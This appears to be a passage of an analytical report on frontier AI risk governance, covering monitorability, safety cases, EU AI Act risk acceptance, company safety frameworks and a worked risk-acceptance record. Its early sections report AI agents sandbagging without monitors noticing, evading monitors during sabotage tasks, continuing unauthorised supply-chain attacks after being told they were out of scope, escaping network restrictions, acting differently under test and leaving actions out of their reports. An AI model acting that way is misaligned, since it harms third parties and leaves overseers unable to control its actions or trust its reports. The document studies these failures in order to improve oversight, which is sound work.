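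OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) acknowledges that Astra's written reasoning is harder to monitor than that of its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra has more control over what it writes and is less likely to include incriminating information. When researchers instructed it to evade detection, it could deliberately underperform in tests without the monitors noticing, and it sometimes evaded the monitors during sabotage tasks.

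This weakens the evidence from the earlier incidents. The long-running model wrote openly about bypassing the scanner, and during the Hugging Face attack one agent wrote that its actions were "arguably unauthorized" and then continued. Monitors that did well on such explicit reasoning may do worse on Astra's. They can still examine what an agent does, but the reasoning often helps them tell whether an unusual action is an honest mistake or a deliberate violation.

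OpenAI gave two main reasons for releasing Astra anyway. The evasion occurred largely in tests where the model was told to evade monitoring, and other tests suggested that Astra was less likely than Sol to violate restrictions. OpenAI treats training the model to behave well as its main protection and monitoring as an additional layer.

The number of violations that go undetected depends on how many a model attempts and what share the monitor misses. Suppose Sol attempts 100 serious violations and the monitor misses 10% of them, so 10 go undetected. If Astra attempts 50 and the monitor misses 20%, 10 still go undetected. If the monitor misses 40% of Astra's attempts, 20 do. OpenAI's overview doesn't give the miss rates needed to make this comparison for ordinary use.

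The evidence that Astra behaves better is also mixed. OpenAI used the hardest ExploitGym tasks to test whether models would attack the surrounding security systems instead of solving the task. *OpenAI's Astra alignment claims are dubious*, a post on the forum LessWrong, also discusses a test of whether models would follow misaligned instructions from other agents. Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) ran its own simulations before the release. Eastern Eye's *OpenAI scraps GPT-6.1 Astra release after safety tests raise concerns* reports that Astra attacked the software supply chain without authorisation, for instance by trying to introduce malicious code into open-source projects.

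| Test | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI: tried to attack surrounding security systems | 56% | 0% |
| OpenAI: followed misaligned instructions on a message board | 52% | 0% |
| AISI: completed an unauthorised supply-chain attack | 6.3% | 29.2% |

Astra looked much safer than Sol in OpenAI's tests but much more dangerous in AISI's. AISI's test and OpenAI's test of attacks on security systems both left out the standard product safeguards, so their absence doesn't explain the disagreement. Astra's greater skill may explain part of it, because AISI counted completed attacks, and a weaker model might attempt one and fail. But Astra sometimes continued after AISI had told it that the target was out of scope, in some cases after recognising this in its reasoning. AISI cautioned that the model may have behaved differently because it suspected it was in a simulation.

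The LessWrong post argues that OpenAI had trained away the particular failures seen in the Hugging Face incident without fixing the underlying problem. As evidence, it cites Astra's much smaller advantage in realistic work settings, a factor of two or three. In a simulation of more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, Astra received about half as many flags as Sol for serious misbehaviour, but almost exactly as many for minor misbehaviour. This suggests that the improvement was uneven, though halving serious failures would still be valuable.

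The fall in serious flags could also mean that the graders missed more of Astra's violations. The number of minor flags didn't change, which is some evidence against this, since graders who were missing more violations in general should have flagged fewer of both kinds. But Astra could still have hidden only its more serious violations.

Transformer also raised the concern that Astra is unusually good at recognising when someone is testing it. If it behaves better in tests and its reasoning doesn't reveal why, OpenAI's main protection and its additional layer could fail at once. *GPT-6 Astra The System Card Alignment and What Comes Next* calls a model that misbehaves less often but hides it better "exactly the scary combination". On 9 September OpenAI revised its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) to say that an absence of observed failures doesn't establish reliability across settings.

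Monitoring therefore provided only limited support for the release. It can stop many ordinary mistakes, especially when the agent's actions are clearly wrong and reversible. To prevent a rare, irreversible action by a model that conceals its intent, OpenAI has to rely mainly on training and on limits on what the model can access.

### Refusing GPT-6.1 Astra

On 28 September OpenAI said it had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. Saachi Jain, the company's head of safety systems, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar" for staying within its authorised scope and for telling users what it had done (Rai, 2026, *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*).

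The model was better than its predecessor at finishing difficult tasks. Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch* reports that it showed less "laziness", OpenAI's term for stopping before a task is done. But it sometimes continued without asking permission, or used outside tools and services when doing so could be unsafe. Jain said it was hard to train an agent to push through obstacles while respecting its limits.

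An agent that is slower to give up finishes more legitimate work, but it is also more likely to do something its user never authorised. Unfinished work is usually easier to correct than an unauthorised action, because the user can see that the agent has stopped and tell it to continue.

An agent's errors are harder to correct when it reports its work inaccurately. Users of a long-running agent can't watch every step, so they often depend on its account of what it did. If the agent deletes a file and leaves this out of its report, the user may not discover the loss until the backup has expired, when it may be too late to restore the file.

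The press reports don't give the rates at which GPT-6.1 Astra exceeded its scope or misreported its work. Free Press Journal's *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor'* says only that the model did worse than the previous version on two safety evaluations, which the original Wall Street Journal report didn't name. Outsiders therefore can't tell whether the model narrowly missed a fixed limit or was much worse than its predecessor.

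Jain's explanation suggests why OpenAI treated the two models differently. OpenAI considers a model's respect for limits its main protection. By OpenAI's own tests, GPT-6 Astra had become better at respecting limits but harder to monitor. GPT-6.1 Astra had become worse at respecting them. Withholding it also meant a smaller loss for users, who already had GPT-6 Astra and would miss only the improvement.

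Refusing to release a model that is worse than its predecessor prevents risk from building up over successive releases, but only if the tests measure the right behaviour. On AISI's test, GPT-6 Astra was much worse than Sol. A developer applying the same rule to that result would have had to hold back GPT-6 Astra too, or explain why its own tests deserved more weight.

### The September pause and the case for stopping first

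In late September OpenAI paused training, evaluation and use with tools for its most capable systems. Digital Trends reports that an agent in a training run had got through a gap in the company's network restrictions. OpenAI stopped that run and halted similar work while it investigated. Eastern Eye, citing the Washington Post, says training would stay paused until OpenAI was confident in its additional safeguards and improvements in the model's behaviour. Reports from the end of September describe the pause as still in force and give no end date.

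The pause apparently did not cover products already on the market. On 29 September, OpenAI updated Astra's system card with a section on "dots", always-on agents powered by GPT-6 Astra.

The new gap appeared within weeks of OpenAI tightening its network controls and restarting its largest training run. The coverage doesn't establish whether the affected run was the restarted one, or how long the agent had outside access. Stopping the run was a better response than the one in June, but containment had again failed before anyone intervened.

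A stricter approach would require a safety case before frontier training continues. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* describes safety cases for deployment. For training, the developer would have to argue that the agents can't cause serious harm while they learn or while staff test them. The Hugging Face attack is a strong reason to extend safety cases to training, because the harm came from a research model that OpenAI never intended to release.

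Requiring a safety case would also change what happens when evidence is lacking. OpenAI has committed to respond, including by slowing or stopping work, whenever it finds that proceeding would pose an unacceptable safety risk. Under that commitment, work can continue until OpenAI finds such a risk. If a safety case were required, the developer couldn't begin or resume the work until it had shown that the risk was acceptable.

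OpenAI took a step in this direction in August, when it held back its largest run while it tested smaller ones and tightened the training environment's security. But its announcement of the restart says only that new requirements were in place, without the argument or test results an outsider would need to judge whether those requirements were sufficient.

A safety case might not have prevented the July attack. OpenAI had tested and validated the sandbox, and the agents escaped through flaws that nobody knew about, so a case written in April could have relied on the same mistaken assumption that the sandbox was secure. It is also hard to argue about the behaviour of a model that does not exist yet. A developer would have to update the case as the model became more capable, and each review would delay legitimate research.

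The case would still have been useful once the assumption proved false. If it had stated that the agents couldn't reach the internet or communicate with one another, the observations in late May would have invalidated it. OpenAI would then have had to stop the work and make a new case before continuing, instead of leaving the decision to the staff who happened to be on call a month later.

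## How accepted risks are written down, approved and reviewed

A company accepts a residual risk whenever it releases a model or lets a worrying test continue. EU law, a voluntary EU code and the companies' own policies all call for some record of that decision. They differ on what counts as acceptable, who decides and when someone has to decide again.

### The legal test

Article 9 of the EU's AI Act requires providers of high-risk AI systems, such as those that screen job applicants, to identify foreseeable risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, reduce them, and keep reviewing them throughout the system's life. Paragraph 5, reproduced in the European Commission's *Article 9*, requires both the remaining risk from each hazard and the overall residual risk to be "judged to be acceptable". A hiring tool with 20 small risks could therefore be unacceptable overall even if each risk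 is acceptable on its own.

The article doesn't define "acceptable" or specify who makes the judgement. It requires providers to test against "probabilistic thresholds" set in advance, but they choose the numbers themselves. It also requires regular review without setting an interval.

Under the EU AI Act's article on risk management, providers must eliminate or reduce risks "in as far as technically feasible", but only risks they can "reasonably" mitigate. The second condition probably means they don't have to use a filter that refuses nearly everything, even though such a filter is easy to build. But the article doesn't explain how to weigh a safeguard against the legitimate use it blocks. *Acceptable risks in Europe's proposed AI Act* called the Commission's draft unworkable for a similar reason, and supported amendments that would have added reasonableness and cost-benefit considerations.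 The final text narrowed the draft's "any" residual risk to "relevant" residual risk.

The Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments that took effect in July 2026, postponed providers' high-risk duties until 2 December 2027 for some systems and 2 August 2028 for others, according to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026).

### The acceptance step in the EU code

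The Act's rules for general-purpose models, such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude, took effect on 2 August 2025, and the Commission's powers to demand information or recall a model began a year later, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025). Companies can use a voluntary code to show that they comply. Its safety chapter covers only the most advanced models, and the experts who led the drafting expected it to apply to about 5 to 15 companies, according to their statement in the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*.

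The European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) sets out how a company should decide whether a risk is acceptable. For each major risk, the company defines measurable tiers based on what a model can do, including at least one tier that the model hasn't reached. It explains how it uses the tiers to judge risk and why this keeps the risk acceptable. It must also include a safety margin for uncertainty, for example in case its tests underestimated the model or attackers get around its safeguards.

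If the risk isn't acceptable, the company is not allowed to proceed. It has to add safeguards and repeat the assessment, and if necessary restrict, withdraw or recall the model.

The main weakness is that a capability tier isn't a limit on risk. Two models may be equally good at finding software vulnerabilities, but one may be open to millions of people and the other only to 50 vetted companies. They would be in the same tier even though the first would be far more likely to contribute to an attack. The code lets companies include risk estimates in their tiers but doesn't require it. Companies must separately estimate the probability and severity of harm, but a label such as "moderate" is enough.

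The code is stronger on what a company must write down. Before release, the company gives the EU's AI Office a report that explains why the risk is acceptable, how the company made the decision, and under what foreseeable conditions the justification would no longer hold. The company therefore has to state what would reopen the decision while it still thinks the release is safe.

The company must update the report if one of those conditions occurs, if the model or its use changes materially, or if new evidence undermines the original tests. A serious incident or near miss is also a ground for an update, even if it involves another company's similar model. For its most capable models, the company must update the report at least every six months, with some exceptions. If it changes a model deliberately, it must finish the new assessment before releasing the change. Otherwise, it only has to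 act within "a reasonable amount of time".

The company must keep detailed records of its tests and safeguards for at least ten years after release. It has to publish a summary only if needed to assess or reduce the risk, so outsiders may see much less than the AI Office does. The report also doesn't have to include how much legitimate use the safeguards block, so a regulator could read all of it and still not know whether the company had rejected a better balance between misses and wrongful blocks.

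### How Anthropic argues that misalignment risk is very low

Anthropic's system cards and risk reports rate misalignment risk, the risk that a model pursues aims its developer never intended. In the system card for Claude Opus 5, dated 24 July 2026, Anthropic based this rating largely on a comparison with Claude Fable 5, which it had rated as posing very low alignment risk. Opus 5 was no more capable overall than Fable 5 and showed "no new concerning alignment properties".

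Anthropic's *Sabotage Risk Report* on an earlier model, Claude Opus 4.6, sets out the kind of argument that supports such a rating. It makes three claims:

- Experience with earlier models and the incentives in training give little reason to expect a dangerously misaligned model.
- Tests before release found no dangerous, coherent goals, and the results are unlikely to be misleading because the model had seen the tests or learned to score well on them.
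- The model could not have undermined those tests, partly because it is unreliable on complex tasks.

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (February 2026) builds its sabotage argument in the same way. Both reports acknowledge limited misalignment in particular contexts. The *Sabotage Risk Report* also considers whether the model can recognise a test.

The third claim supports the second, because test results mean little if the model could have faked them. The third claim is also likely to weaken first. Opus 5 was better than its predecessor at long, complex work, and each such improvement makes it harder to argue that a model is too unreliable to deceive its developer. A company may therefore have to raise its risk rating even if a new model behaves no worse in tests than the old one.

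thezvi's *Claude Opus 5* quotes the risk rating for Opus 5 as "very low, but higher than for models released before Mythos Preview". So Anthropic considered the risk higher than it had been a few months earlier but again called it "very low". A change to "low" would be easier to notice, but readers still couldn't tell whether the estimated risk had doubled or increased tenfold.

Thezvi is sceptical about using a model's failures as evidence that it lacks ability. Opus 5 did badly in some research experiments, but thezvi points out that no sensible user would let it sit idle for eight hours of an expensive 24-hour study. This objection is strong when a person is directing the model, for example to speed up AI research, but weaker for sabotage, because nobody would correct the mistakes of a model acting against its developer.

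Anthropic's summer 2026 risk report covers the situation as of 15 July, nine days before the Opus 5 system card. *Making sense of the misalignment risk model*, a post on LessWrong, notes that the report therefore leaves out Opus 5. The system card filled the gap by comparing Opus 5 with Fable 5. This is practical for one model, but relying on it repeatedly would let risk accumulate.

According to the LessWrong post, the report covers three catastrophic risks: misalignment in high-stakes settings, automated AI research, and chemical and biological weapons. Its arguments about the last two are less formal. The report doesn't cover everyday failures, such as a model giving people false information. These do less harm each time but happen far more often, so a company needs another record for them.

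### Who accepts the risk

The code divides responsibility for major risks among four roles. Under its recommended arrangement, the executives who run research or product development own the risks their work creates. Another executive, who must not run those activities, monitors how they manage those risks. A board committee oversees the process, and an audit function checks that it is adequate.

The advantage of making the head of product the risk owner is that they can delay a release or pay for a better safeguard. But they are usually also under pressure to release on time. The separate monitor is meant to counter this conflict of interest, but can do so only if the owner has to answer the monitor's objections in writing.

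OpenAI's Preparedness Framework makes a group responsible for accepting risks: "Leadership is responsible for all final decisions, including accepting residual risks" (quoted in Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025, *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*). An internal Safety Advisory Group reviews the evidence and makes recommendations, but leadership can decide without it. A board committee can examine decisions, and the board can reverse them.

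Under Anthropic's May 2025 policy, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, an executive in charge of carrying out the policy, made the final decision and shared it with the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate oversight body. About once a year, an outside firm was to review whether Anthropic had followed its procedures, but not whether its decisions were right.

OpenAI's arrangement gives the board more explicit power to overrule executives, while Anthropic's made it easier to identify who was responsible. A company could do both by naming one executive who accepts the risk and giving an independent committee the power to reverse the decision.

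### What outside reviewers found

Stelling and colleagues scored the published safety frameworks of twelve AI companies against 65 criteria, which they adapted from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. One criterion is whether the company states the maximum risk it will accept. Scores run from 0%, for no mention, to 100%. Two researchers did the initial scoring, and two others checked all 780 scores for consistency.

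| Area | Median company | Highest-scoring company | Best score on each criterion, combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identifying risks | 16% | OpenAI, 32% | 47% |
| Analysing and evaluating risks | 17% | OpenAI, 28% | 39% |
| Reducing risks | 21% | Anthropic, 41% | 54% |
| Governance | 20% | Anthropic, 49% | 75% |
| Overall | 18% | Anthropic, 34% | 54% |

The last column combines the best practice found at any company on each criterion. Its governance scores are far above typical, so most companies could improve a great deal by copying arrangements others already have. Its scores for risk analysis are much lower, perhaps because nobody yet has good methods.

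None of the frameworks gives the probability at which a given amount of harm becomes unacceptable to the company. OpenAI counts harm as severe if it kills or gravely injures thousands of people or does hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage, but doesn't state what chance of such harm it would accept. No company commits to a measurable standard for its safeguards, such as a jailbreak success rate below 1%. Companies can set such limits, since Anthropic's researchers capped how many additional harmless requests their 2025 classifiers could block. The published frameworks set no comparable limit on how many harmful requests can get through.

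Companies described their procedures better. Ten of the twelve scored at least 50% for explaining how they decide whether to go ahead with a model. A reader can often learn who will discuss a release, but not what level of risk would make them refuse it.

The frameworks also use different baselines. Google DeepMind compares some dangerous abilities with those of "widely available" models. Meta's threshold applies only if its model would "uniquely enable" a catastrophic scenario. If two companies released models with the same dangerous ability in the same week, each could argue that its own model wasn't unique.

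The scores deserve some caution. They measure what companies promise in one document, and companies may do more or less than that. xAI, for instance, released Grok 4 without a model card, although it had committed in its framework to sharing test results. Scoring also involves judgement, so the one-point gap between Anthropic (34%) and OpenAI (33%) means very little. Stelling and colleagues worked at SaferAI, which had helped write the framework of G42, the company that came third. They disclose this and publish the reasoning behind every score, so readers can check individual judgements.

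Rankings also depend on what reviewers measure. Stelling and colleagues gave Meta 21% and Google DeepMind 20%, while AI Lab Watch, which considers a wider range of safety work, gave them 5% and 20% respectively. The specific omissions are therefore better evidence than the ranking, since anyone can check whether a framework contains a numerical limit.

### What a safety case would add

Companies in industries with established safety rules often have to present a safety case. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* explains that developers of safety-critical systems start the case when development begins and maintain it until they retire the system. AI developers have mostly used safety cases after a model is finished, to justify releasing it.

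How a system is designed counts as evidence of its safety, along with test results. An aircraft engine is safe because its engineers made choices that reduce the chance of harm, and bird-strike tests are only one part of the argument. A developer who reports only that the tests found no problems has left out most of the reasons for confidence. Anthropic's sabotage argument goes somewhat beyond test results, because its first claim covers how training shapes the model.

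A safety case also has to explain how its evidence supports its conclusion. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* criticises a published example that moves straight from evidence to the claim that a system poses no risk of a new kind of cyberattack. A test score can support such a claim only if the developer also explains why the test resembles real attacks and why a failure in the test means a real attack would fail too.

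Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, has argued that safety cases harm people's reasoning and that developers should focus on collecting evidence. Someone whose job is to write a case for release will tend to look for reasons to release. Safety engineers call the result "paper safety", a document written to justify a decision already made. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* replies that for a good case, developers gather evidence about risks throughout development, when the findings can still change the design.

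A named risk owner has a reason to read the safety case sceptically, which can help prevent safety that exists only on paper. Of the twelve AI companies that Stelling and colleagues assessed, only Microsoft explicitly designated risk owners, and nine scored 25% or less on this criterion. At OpenAI in June 2026, on-call staff advised that a test didn't need to stop after a security alert. If one executive had owned the risk of agents escaping, the staff would have known whom to call, and that executive would have had to justify continuing.

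### An acceptance record

A record of an accepted failure should contain the information a later reviewer will need. It should define the failure, give its rate with the denominator and a margin of error, state how many people are affected at that rate, and describe the worst plausible case. It must also list the safeguards that limit the harm, the person who accepted the risk, the date the acceptance expires, and the events that would trigger an earlier review.

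The record should also include the alternatives the company rejected and the drawbacks each would have had for users. AWS's *RAIRC04-BP02 Consider trade-offs between release criteria* recommends recording final thresholds, conflicts between goals and the reasons for each trade-off. Without this information, a new manager can't tell whether the company rejected a stricter filter for good reason or never considered it.

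Suppose an online retailer wants its AI assistant to answer questions about refunds. The assistant sometimes gets the rules wrong. A completed record might look like this:

| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Failure | The assistant states a refund rule that contradicts company policy. Denominator: conversations about refunds. |
| Rate | 24 failures in 4,000 randomly chosen conversations, or 0.6% (95% interval 0.4% to 0.9%). The limit, set before the test, is 1% at the top of the interval. |
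| Exposure | 5,000 refund conversations a day, so about 30 failures. In about 10 of these, the assistant refuses a refund that the customer is entitled to. |
| Worst case | A customer keeps using a dangerous product that the manufacturer has recalled. With the controls below, the worst remaining case is a customer who throws away an expensive item after a wrongful refusal. |
| Rejected: staff answer every refund question | 5,000 customers a day would wait about 20 minutes. Staff made the same error in 5 of 1,000 conversations. |
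| Rejected: staff check uncertain answers | This would prevent about 15 failures a day but delay 600 correct answers by about 20 minutes each. |
| Controls | Ordinary software sends every conversation about a recalled product to staff. Every refusal includes a button that asks a person to review it. The company honours mistaken promises. |
| Owner | Joan Pritchard, head of customer operations. The head of compliance checked the sample and can appeal to the board's risk committee. |
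| Expiry | 30 April 2027, six months after signing. If nobody renews the record, refund questions go to staff. |
| Reopening triggers | 13 or more failures in a weekly sample of 1,000; any answer from the assistant about a recalled product; a new model or refund policy; more than 10,000 refund conversations a day; a filter that delays fewer than 10 correct answers for each failure it prevents. |

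The assistant passes because the company tested enough conversations. If the company had found 6 failures in 1,000, the measured rate would still be 0.6%, but the interval would extend to about 1.3%, and the assistant would fail. Requiring the top of the interval to be below the limit gives the company a reason to test more. If only the measured rate had to be below the limit, an assistant could pass by luck on a small sample.

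Pritchard is agreeing to an exposure of about 5,400 wrong answers to customers over six months, about 1,800 of which will wrongly refuse a refund. The true figures could plausibly be much higher or lower, especially for wrong refusals, because the sample contained only eight of them. The company also doesn't know how many customers will use the review button, so it should measure this before renewing the record.

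The rejected alternatives make the decision easier to defend. Having staff answer everything would cause long waits without clearly reducing errors, since the staff error rate was 0.5%, close to the assistant's. Checking uncertain answers would delay 40 correct answers by a total of about 13 hours for each failure it prevented. A reviewer might think preventing a wrongful refusal is worth 13 hours of waiting but preventing a mistaken promise isn't, because the company pays for mistaken promises. That would be a good reason to ask for a version of the filter that checks only refusals.

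The first trigger has its own trade-off between misses and false alarms. At a failure rate of 0.6%, a weekly sample of 1,000 contains six failures on average, and would reach the trigger of 13 by chance only about once in two years. But if the true rate doubled, the sample would reach 13 in only 42% of weeks, so the company would take 2.4 weeks on average to notice. Lowering the trigger to 10 would reduce the average delay to 1.3 weeks but add about four unnecessary reviews a year. The lower trigger is probably better, since a review takes a few people an afternoon and each week of delay would mean about 210 extra wrong answers.

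Most review triggers depend on someone noticing a change, but the expiry date takes effect even if nobody is paying attention. Because acceptance of the risk then ends by default, the people who want to continue have to justify it, as they would in a safety case for training.

### Criteria that loosen under pressure

A limit set in advance is useful only if the company keeps to it when it becomes inconvenient. Stelling and colleagues found that several companies had weakened their commitments. In February 2025 xAI published a draft framework with specific capability thresholds. In July it released Grok 4, which exceeded the draft's thresholds for hacking ability. The final framework, published in August, no longer contained them.

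xAI also replaced "would" with "may" in several commitments. Google DeepMind replaced a threshold that mentioned doubling the pace of AI research with a general reference to "substantially accelerating" it. The company also began allowing comparisons with competitors' models to help justify a release. Neither company clearly explained its changes, which could reflect better understanding, commercial pressure or both.

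The best-known change was to Anthropic's policy, which had committed the company not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm unless its safeguards kept the risk acceptable. Version 3, released in February 2026, removed its commitment to pause whether or not competitors did. Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor, according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026).

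The case for the change is that a pause by one company may do little good. If competitors continue, the dangerous capability arrives anyway, and the company that paused has less influence over how the industry handles it. Anthropic had already used similar reasoning in its 2025 policy. That policy allowed it to lower its safeguards if a competitor released an equally dangerous model without them, because Anthropic's contribution to the risk would then be small. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, has warned that fixed thresholds could put careful companies at a disadvantage.

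Critics worry that if every company adopts such conditions, each one that lowers its standards will also lower the baseline for the others, and all of them could end up accepting a risk that none would have accepted alone. A commitment that lapses when competition is close also offers the least protection when commercial pressure is greatest.

The argument for the change is stronger for some harms than for others. If a criminal can get the same help from a competitor's model, withholding one model may prevent little harm. But when a company's own agents break into another company's servers, as OpenAI's did in July 2026, a pause by that company would prevent the harm, however reckless its competitors are. A policy could therefore let a company take competitors into account when it assesses misuse, but keep an unconditional commitment to pause when its own systems fail. OpenAI's pauses in August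 and September suggest that a leading developer can withstand at least a short one.

Stelling and colleagues credit Anthropic with publishing extensive reasons for the change, which allowed outsiders to dispute it. The EU code requires companies to keep a changelog that explains how and why they changed their frameworks. These explanations make a weaker standard visible, but a company can still weaken its standard whenever a model fails to meet it.

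Two further rules would make that harder. The company could refuse to apply a looser criterion to any model it had already tested, and it could require someone other than the risk owner to approve the change. If the retailer's next assistant gave wrong answers in 1.5% of conversations, Pritchard couldn't raise the limit to 2% and release the assistant the same week. She might still have a good case for a higher limit, for instance if a larger check showed that staff made errors 2% of the time. The record should then show that the assistant failed under the old limit, so that the next reviewer can see how much the limit has changed.
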